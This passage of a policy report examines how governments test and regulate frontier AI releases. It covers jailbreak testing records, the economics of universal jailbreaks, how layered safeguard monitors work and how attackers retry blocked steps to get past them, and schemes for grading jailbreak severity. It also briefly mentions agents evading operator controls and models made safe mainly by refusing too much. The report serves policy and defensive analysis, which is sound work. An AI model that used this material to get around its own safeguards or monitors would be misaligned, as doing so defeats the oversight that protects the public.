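The review also led OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’* reports that Altman told CNBC officials had tested GPT-5.6 and raised concerns, and that OpenAI "made many changes through the process". The 13-day delay was worthwhile if those changes closed serious gaps, but if they mostly made the model refuse more harmless requests, customers waited longer for a less useful model. Altman's remark doesn't show which happened, and the government has published no findings that would.

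Accounts also differ on how far officials chose the early users. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios reported that the government had approved them, and Altman's memo described government approval of each customer. The memo is probably more reliable, because Altman wrote it for his own staff, whereas OpenAI published the post while it still needed the administration's goodwill. Either way, officials had more influence over the list than OpenAI wanted.

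### What "voluntary" meant

A White House official disputed that OpenAI had received approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause in the executive order that rules out mandatory licensing and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

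This seems right as a matter of law. No American statute required OpenAI to get approval before releasing GPT-5.6, and the administration did not claim that one did. But a request is voluntary in practice only if a company can refuse it without suffering for it. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The official who signed that order then called Altman to tell him to wait for more agencies, and a chief executive would have had to be very confident to launch anyway.

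Critics on both the left and the right reached this conclusion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the Lawfare article on the secret framework, so the two shouldn't count as separate opinions. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the preview began, also describes an involuntary approval system. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Washenko (2026) used the subheading "So much for voluntary review" in an Engadget report, *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

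OpenAI might, however, have limited the release even if nobody had asked it to. The company wrote in its launch post that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level for hacking, but that tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for "a phased release". Still, a preview for 20 companies is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that he had planned an open launch. OpenAI had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to avoid a fight with the government.

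No developer is known to have refused such a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. Just Security expected the courts to immediately block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. A developer in OpenAI's position would have had little to challenge in court, because it had received a request rather than an order. Anthropic did face an order, but it had its models back after 19 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. The legal right to refuse is therefore of little use when the delay is a couple of weeks, though it would matter much more if officials asked a company to wait six months.

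The secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner suggests that a president could give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor that the president's family had invested in released its own. He does not claim that either has happened. He also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so. Officials would have to disclose any decision to use that power, courts could review the decision, and Congress might be able to override it.

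That proposal would give the government more legal power than it claimed over GPT-5.6, but it might leave developers freer because they would know which decisions they could challenge. They don't know that when the government intervenes in individual companies, a practice Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy."

### The state of the government's testing centre

The centre that tested GPT-5.6 has a small budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its counterpart. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would have cost about $1 million, or a tenth of that budget, at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour.

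The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was acting director, and other staff had left. The centre's new name, CAISSI, stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

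The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations of how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still advises developers, and in October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover cases in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) gets around its operator's controls. One of the practices is to confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work.

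Government testing achieves less when the results are not published. A published evaluation lets customers compare models and shows other developers what level of safety officials accepted. Without one, the public has to rely on whichever results the developer chooses to share, as it did with Fable 5.

Testing also has problems that more money would not solve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. Older tests check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss serious mistakes the agent made along the way. To catch these, testers have to examine every step, which takes more work for each model.

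OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may well prefer a strong tester to a weak one if its release has to wait for the result. Some people hope the centre's new informal reporting line to the White House will bring it more funding, though critics fear officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that the administration is encouraging companies to set up their own checks and hire outside evaluators but hasn't explained what government testing is for once they have done so.

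### The White House accord

Koepke's question arises from the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

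None of these layers gives officials a say over a release. The reports go to the company's own board. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord does not prescribe a particular testing method. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring was poor, the company could still release its next model that week without breaking the accord.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House used looser wording for the board committees, saying the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same January date. The signatories will write the standards themselves, so the January documents will show whether the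 accord commits them to anything they weren't already doing.

The accord is not a law, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. This would work best for specific promises, because it is much easier to show that a company failed to hire an auditor by the end of the year than that its controls were not "robust". The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, liked the accord's flexibility. But it complained that companies still don't know when the government can intervene in the market, on what grounds or with what tools, which was the main question the Fable 5 order had raised.

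### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Union has the clearest written power to remove a frontier model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval before release.

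The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments, so it need not respond to a weakness with an immediate recall.

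California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check the evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law responds to this difficulty by producing evidence that legislators can use to write a stricter law.

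New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to Ziosi. Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. AISI tests them under voluntary agreements with the developers, and its larger budget gives it more capacity than its American counterpart but no more authority over a release.

| Rule | What triggers it | Before or after release | Can officials block a model? | Does it bind? |
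|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Before release to trusted partners | No | No, developers volunteer |
| White House accord | A company's signature | During training and deployment | No | Not as law, though the FTC might act on a broken promise |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Duties apply from release, with notification sometimes earlier; most enforcement comes afterwards | Yes, the Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
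| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Report by the time of release, incident reports afterwards | No | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers, on California's pattern | Mainly disclosure, on California's pattern | California's pattern includes no such power | Yes, once in force |
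| UK practice | An agreement between AISI and the developer | Both | No | No |

None of these rules requires models to resist every jailbreak before release. The state laws allow penalties for developers that hide or misdescribe their safety work. A developer that honestly reports a weak safeguard might still face lawsuits or lose customers, so disclosure gives developers some reason to improve their safeguards.

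The Commission would have more room to act if a case like Fable 5's arose in Europe. Its powers concern systemic risk, so a narrow jailbreak that produced only what other public models already provide would probably be a weak reason for a recall. A jailbreak that gave users access to a model's most dangerous hacking abilities would be a much stronger reason. The Act does not define the boundary between these cases, and the Commission has had these powers only since August.

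The Commission's reach also ends at the European market, so a developer that found its demands too strict could keep selling elsewhere.

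## Whether any model can resist every jailbreak

The rule Anthropic described in June 2026 makes no allowance for how serious a jailbreak is, unlike the European Commission's powers. Whether it would halt releases depends on whether every frontier model has jailbreaks. Anthropic clearly benefited from saying that perfect resistance is probably impossible, but government testers had already found much the same. They had also found that some models take far more work to jailbreak than others, which matters for any rule that doesn't require perfect resistance.

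### The testing record

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, though it may not have attacked the safeguards of all of them.

By the spring of 2026, AISI's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. They had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what may be the same test, in which AISI's experts found a universal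 jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports on tests of 22 anonymised models, all of which failed at least some of the time. The 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful responses or actions, or about 1 success in 29 attempts. That average mixes strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to the best-protected ones. It is still a big improvement on one of AISI's early rounds of testing, in which the institute got past the safeguards of four models in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

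No model in this record has resisted every jailbreak, but a future design could. Still, developers can't simply wait for more capable models to solve the problem. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported only a weak relationship between a model's score on capability benchmarks and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, attributes the improvement in safeguards to the engineering effort that some companies have put into them.

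### Tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The two models at the centre of the June 2026 disputes were among the most heavily tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe attacks by company staff, contractors and AISI. The table lists the main tests of the safeguards against hacking. Many of Anthropic's testers attacked Opus 4.8, an older model fitted with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5.

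| Safeguards | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Public contest with rewards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Fable 5 | Private contest with rewards | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
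| Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One working attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Universal jailbreaks, the best of which OpenAI then blocked |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | More than a month | OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch |
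| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Several rounds, often only hours for each jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic modelled this on its earlier "constitutional classifiers". To test the system, the company chose hacking tasks that its less capable models could usually complete, so that it could attribute a failure to the safeguards and not to the difficulty of the task.

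Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and retry after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their ordinary safeguards, but Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Anthropic's models thus became much more resistant to this attacker in a short time, though Anthropic designed both the attacker and the defence.

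Anthropic acknowledges that contest participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, while real attackers could do both. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* also quotes the company as saying that the contest tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage", and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on harder, more realistic tasks in its production system. Trajectory Labs' attack on Firefox used Opus 4.8, so it doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that realistic tasks were not completely out of reach.

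The safeguards missed a few cases even when no attacker was trying to evade them. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark in which models write exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's code, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made repairs.

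That zero applies to one attack, and AISI kept finding other universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. These also seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one that AISI reported before the launch, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

OpenAI gave AISI's testers information that a criminal would not have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. An outsider would presumably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer. AISI also warned that its times for Fable 5 could not be compared with its times for other models, because it had to adapt its methods quickly to a new kind of long task. The results therefore don't establish that Fable 5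 was better protected than GPT-5.6.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, independently tested four models in July 2026 and described the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them automatically. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed with expert guidance against each model. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

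FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 in the same month that OpenAI reported that AISI had repeatedly found them. Both results are credible because FAR.AI relied on known techniques, while AISI's experts developed new attacks with inside information. But a regulator who saw only FAR.AI's result might have concluded that GPT-5.6 had no universal jailbreaks.

There is less published evidence on the newer models. GPT-6 Astra did not resist jailbreaks perfectly in OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This differs from its claim for Fable 5, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

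### Why more testing makes the rule harder to meet

A rule of "no known jailbreak" is very demanding for a popular product because many people will try to jailbreak it. If each attempt has some probability p of succeeding, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as n grows.

If p is 1 in 100,000, the safeguards stop 99.999% of attempts, which is better than most of the results above. The chance that every attempt fails would then be about 90% for 10,000 attempts, 37% for 100,000, and 1 in 22,000 for a million. A model with 200 million users would reach a million attempts if one user in a thousand tried five times.

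For the model to have a 95% chance of resisting a million attempts, the developer would have to reduce p to about 1 in 20 million. With ten times as many attempts, p would have to be ten times smaller. The same model and safeguards could therefore satisfy the rule in a small preview and break it after a public launch.

Showing in advance that a model's failure rate is that low would be even harder. Anthropic's public contest produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts. There would still have been about a 5% chance of that result if the true rate had been 1 in 33,000, which would mean about 30 universal jailbreaks in a million attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 20 million, testers would need about 60 million attempts without a universal jailbreak, 600 times as many as the contest received.

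Real attempts are not independent, which can skew the calculation in either direction. Many users copy the same published tricks, and a thousand repetitions of a trick that the safeguards block add almost nothing to the risk. A model might also have no weakness that ordinary users' methods can exploit. If the chance of that is 50%, the model has at least a 50% chance of resisting all their attempts, however many of them try. The figure of 1 in 22,000 is therefore too pessimistic for some models.

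On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures and tell each other what works. AISI took about two days to extend its first Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to parts of longer tasks. Skill also matters. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts helped design. An average value of p understates the chance of success for the few most capable attackers, and a model fails a strict rule if even one of them succeeds.

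Developers also fix the vulnerabilities they find, which lowers p for attacks that resemble the known ones. But under the rule Anthropic described, the first successful attack would already have triggered the recall.

Blocking fewer requests also reduces the number of possible jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not. Getting that help is therefore no longer a jailbreak, even though Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Fable 5.

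### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The strongest evidence of progress is AISI's 2025 comparison of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer model. Davies gives times of 10 minutes and seven hours, presumably for the same two models.

The improvement was uneven. Davies reported that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get some other harmful content. He also found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Developers have concentrated on the dangers that worry them most, so a single figure for a model's resistance can mislead. For example, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult test but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

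It is unclear whether the effort needed to jailbreak a model has kept growing at a similar rate. AISI needed about six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's model in the spring of 2026, and often only hours for each universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6. Fable 5 resisted jailbreaking for longer on complete tasks, but AISI was still working on its attack when the model came out. AISI's access and methods differed each time, so these figures don't form a trend, but they suggest the jump in 2025 was a large one-off gain for the companies that invested in safeguards.

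FAR.AI compared companies by estimating what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which put the cost above $14,000. FAR.AI says these sums measure how hard the search is and are not market prices. It also held back some attacks, and it expects skilled attackers to do better than its basic search.

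Having to spend $14,000 or a day of expert work on a jailbreak would stop a curious teenager and most petty criminals, but not an intelligence service or a criminal gang that expected to steal millions. Developers therefore rely on attackers having to overcome the safeguards many times. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that if each one needs its own jailbreak, the money or work required rises exponentially. So it worries much less about narrow jailbreaks than about universal ones.

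OpenAI's argument is sound if a block ends the attack. If an attack has 100 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards at each step 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. But an attacker who can repeat a blocked step needs about 111 attempts in total to complete all 100 steps. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to notice repeated blocks and restrict or ban the account. Anthropic likewise keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and accepts that some customers dislike this.

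Part of the extra resistance comes from blocking more requests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. A developer can nearly always make jailbreaks rarer by having the model refuse more requests, so a very strict standard could leave the public with a model that is safe mainly because it refuses too much.

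### Standards that a model could meet

A regulator could allow narrow jailbreaks and forbid universal ones. Fable 5 might have passed that test, since Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it launched the model or relaunched it on 1 July. GPT-5.6 would have failed if AISI had to finish a round of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, but it would probably have passed if OpenAI only had to fix the ones AISI reported.

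The regulator would also have to define "universal". Anthropic calls a cyber jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks. OpenAI uses the word for a jailbreak that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned, and FAR.AI for one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but could not reliably get it to carry out long tasks. That jailbreak might count as universal in a test made up of questions but not in one made up of complete attacks.

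Even the rule against universal jailbreaks has the problem the calculation showed. If it covers any universal jailbreak that anyone ever finds, a popular model will probably violate it eventually, though later than it would violate a rule against narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually.

A standard based on attackers' effort avoids this by fixing the amount of testing in advance. For example, a model might have to withstand 100 hours of attack by qualified experts before release. The number of people who later use the model doesn't make the test harder to pass. Anthropic already has a goal of this kind, as it expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also counts the effort needed to find and use a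 jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

The number of hours would mean little unless the regulator also specified who the testers were and what they could see. GPT-5.6 might fail a 100-hour test if the testers had the access AISI had, but pass if they had only an ordinary customer's. Testers with privileged access find more weaknesses, which is what a developer needs before launch, while tests with ordinary access give a better estimate of what an attacker would face. A regulator could reasonably use privileged testing to decide what needs repair and ordinary-access testing to decide whether to permit the release.

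FAR.AI has proposed a lower bar, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against, so some developers should be able to meet it at any given time. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in FAR.AI's tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed stronger safeguards to meet the standard. FAR.AI says the necessary defences are publicly described and already in use. If so, a rule based on its standard would delay models from companies that had invested too little in safeguards, without halting releases across the industry.

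But such a bar would not stop the most capable attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI broke its safeguards within hours. A regulator who wanted to stop attackers as skilled as AISI's staff would have to set a much higher bar, and no published result shows that any current model could clear it. The regulator would have to set the bar between these two levels, based on how much damage the model could do once jailbroken.

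Any level would also need regular revision, because software is taking over some of the experts' work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, so developers can apparently adapt too. But as the tools improve, an attacker will get more done in 100 hours, and a model that passed the test at launch might fail it a year later.

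## Deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to block a model

A regulator who accepts that every model has jailbreaks can still grade them and block a model only for serious ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a common measure of severity. It cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If the proof is right, some jailbreak always exists, but it might be very hard to find or might unlock nothing dangerous. A grading system tries to measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and how dangerous its results are.

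### The four criteria

When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a grading system that it had started to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.
2. Breadth is how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on.
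3. Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

In a fuller draft in July, Anthropic separates skill at hacking, which belongs under capability gain, from skill at using AI models, which belongs under ease of weaponization. For example, a jailbreak might take an expert prompter many attempts and still produce work that speeds up the best human hackers.

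The July draft adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed one new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly repair the safeguards.

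In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scores, which run from 0 to 3.

| Criterion (Anthropic's name) | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About the same hacking ability as the model has without safeguards |
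| Capability scope (breadth) | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment (ease of weaponization) | Experts must keep steering the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery (discoverability) | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

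The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then, so there is no finished version to adopt yet. The framework also covers only hacking. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it aims to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a separate scale.

### The comparison with software flaws

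Both frameworks resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber thinks a common language of this kind is valuable but warns against misusing it as people misused CVSS. Federal agencies and many companies set repair deadlines from the CVSS score alone, although the score did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected system. Research published by the ACM, a computing society, found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method based on more factors.

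The jailbreak criteria have a similar gap, because none of them covers whether anyone is using the technique. Officials considering a recall would surely want to know that. However, Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

Resilient Cyber also wants a score to reflect what the jailbroken model is connected to, since a customer service chatbot can do less damage than an AI agent that controls a company's servers. According to Kumari, Microsoft likewise says people should judge an incident by its consequences. This matters most when an attacker hijacks somebody else's AI system. In the Fable 5 dispute, the worry was that people would use their own accounts to attack others. Such attackers choose what to connect the model to, so officials can learn more from the capability gain than from any one customer's setup.

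When a software flaw gets a high CVSS score, the vendor normally repairs it and keeps selling the software. Anthropic intends its own jailbreak scale to work in much the same way, and promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A government that wanted to use the scale to block models would have to add a cut-off, and experience with CVSS offers little guidance on where to set it.

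### The comparison tests on Amazon's findings

Before they restricted Fable 5, officials had heard an argument about how much capability the jailbreak added. *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*, by letsgetspatial, cites David Sacks as writing that Anthropic had called the problem narrow and reproducible on other models.

Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Those three could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws, as could every other model Anthropic tried: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

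If that is right, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product and had a strong interest in this result. It did not report how many attempts each model had, or whether the testers told the models where to look, which matters because spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Outsiders could settle this by repeating the tests, but they would need Amazon's report.

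The tests also covered only what Fable 5 had done in that report. They don't show what the same technique might have let the model do against harder targets, which was the more serious worry. To find out, testers would have to apply the technique to difficult hacking tasks and compare the results with those of the model without safeguards, as OpenAI did with its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6. Anthropic has not published such a test.

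Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, objected to calling the finding a jailbreak. Letsgetspatial quotes her as saying that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way, or defence won't scale to match attackers. None of the four criteria measures the value to defenders, so a jailbreak that helped both sides would get the same score as one that helped only criminals, provided the attackers gained equally.

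Anthropic considers defenders when it decides what to block, but its risk categories make the exploit demonstration hard to classify. Its July post rates finding flaws as low-risk when other models can already find them, because the work is mostly defensive. It rates developing exploits as high-risk and says Fable 5 should block it. On 30 June, Anthropic had described Amazon's finding as routine defensive work. A short script that triggers a flaw to check a repair might count as either defensive work or exploit development. If it counts as exploit development, the safeguards failed to stop something Anthropic meant to block, even though the attacker gained nothing new.

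### Combining the scores

Two regulators who agree on every score can still reach opposite decisions if they combine the scores differently. The table gives invented scores for five jailbreaks on a scale of 0 to 3.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
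| Universal, found with privileged access | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Weak but well known | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Powerful but obscure | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose a regulator adds up the scores and blocks any model with a jailbreak whose total reaches a cut-off. A cut-off of 5 would block both the model with the narrow jailbreak and the model with the first universal one. A cut-off of 8 would block only the second model, and a cut-off of 10 would block neither. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can still score as much as 6 if it is easy to use and widely known, so a low cut-off comes close to the rule that Anthropic said would halt releases.

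If the regulator multiplies the scores instead, the narrow jailbreak gets 0 and can never block a model, while the universal one gets 18. But a zero on any criterion then clears the model. The Forum gives 0 for ease of discovery when finding the jailbreak takes privileged access, which the UK AI Security Institute had when it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. A regulator that multiplied the scores would therefore ignore a technique that unlocked nearly all of a model's hacking ability until somebody without privileged access could find it, and by then criminals might have it too.

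Neither method separates the last two jailbreaks in the table, a popular trick that helps a little and a difficult technique that helps a lot. Both have a sum of 8 and a product of 9. A regulator who considers the difficult technique more dangerous has to give capability gain more weight. The Forum does this by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's draft gives capability gain special weight only when it is zero, and otherwise relies on assessors to raise the level.

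Other scoring systems leave out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people who report jailbreaks, uses a weighted sum from 0 to 10, with up to 4 points depending on how many developers and models the technique affects. A technique that works on every company's models would therefore score higher with 0DIN, but the help it gives might count for less under Anthropic's criteria because attackers could get it anywhere. 0DIN's weighting makes sense for ranking techniques but would be a poor basis for recalling one company's model.

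### The rising baseline

People judged models by the added risk they pose before anyone graded jailbreaks this way. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the danger of releasing an open-weight model should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. A model that explains how to make a weapon adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation. They concluded that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

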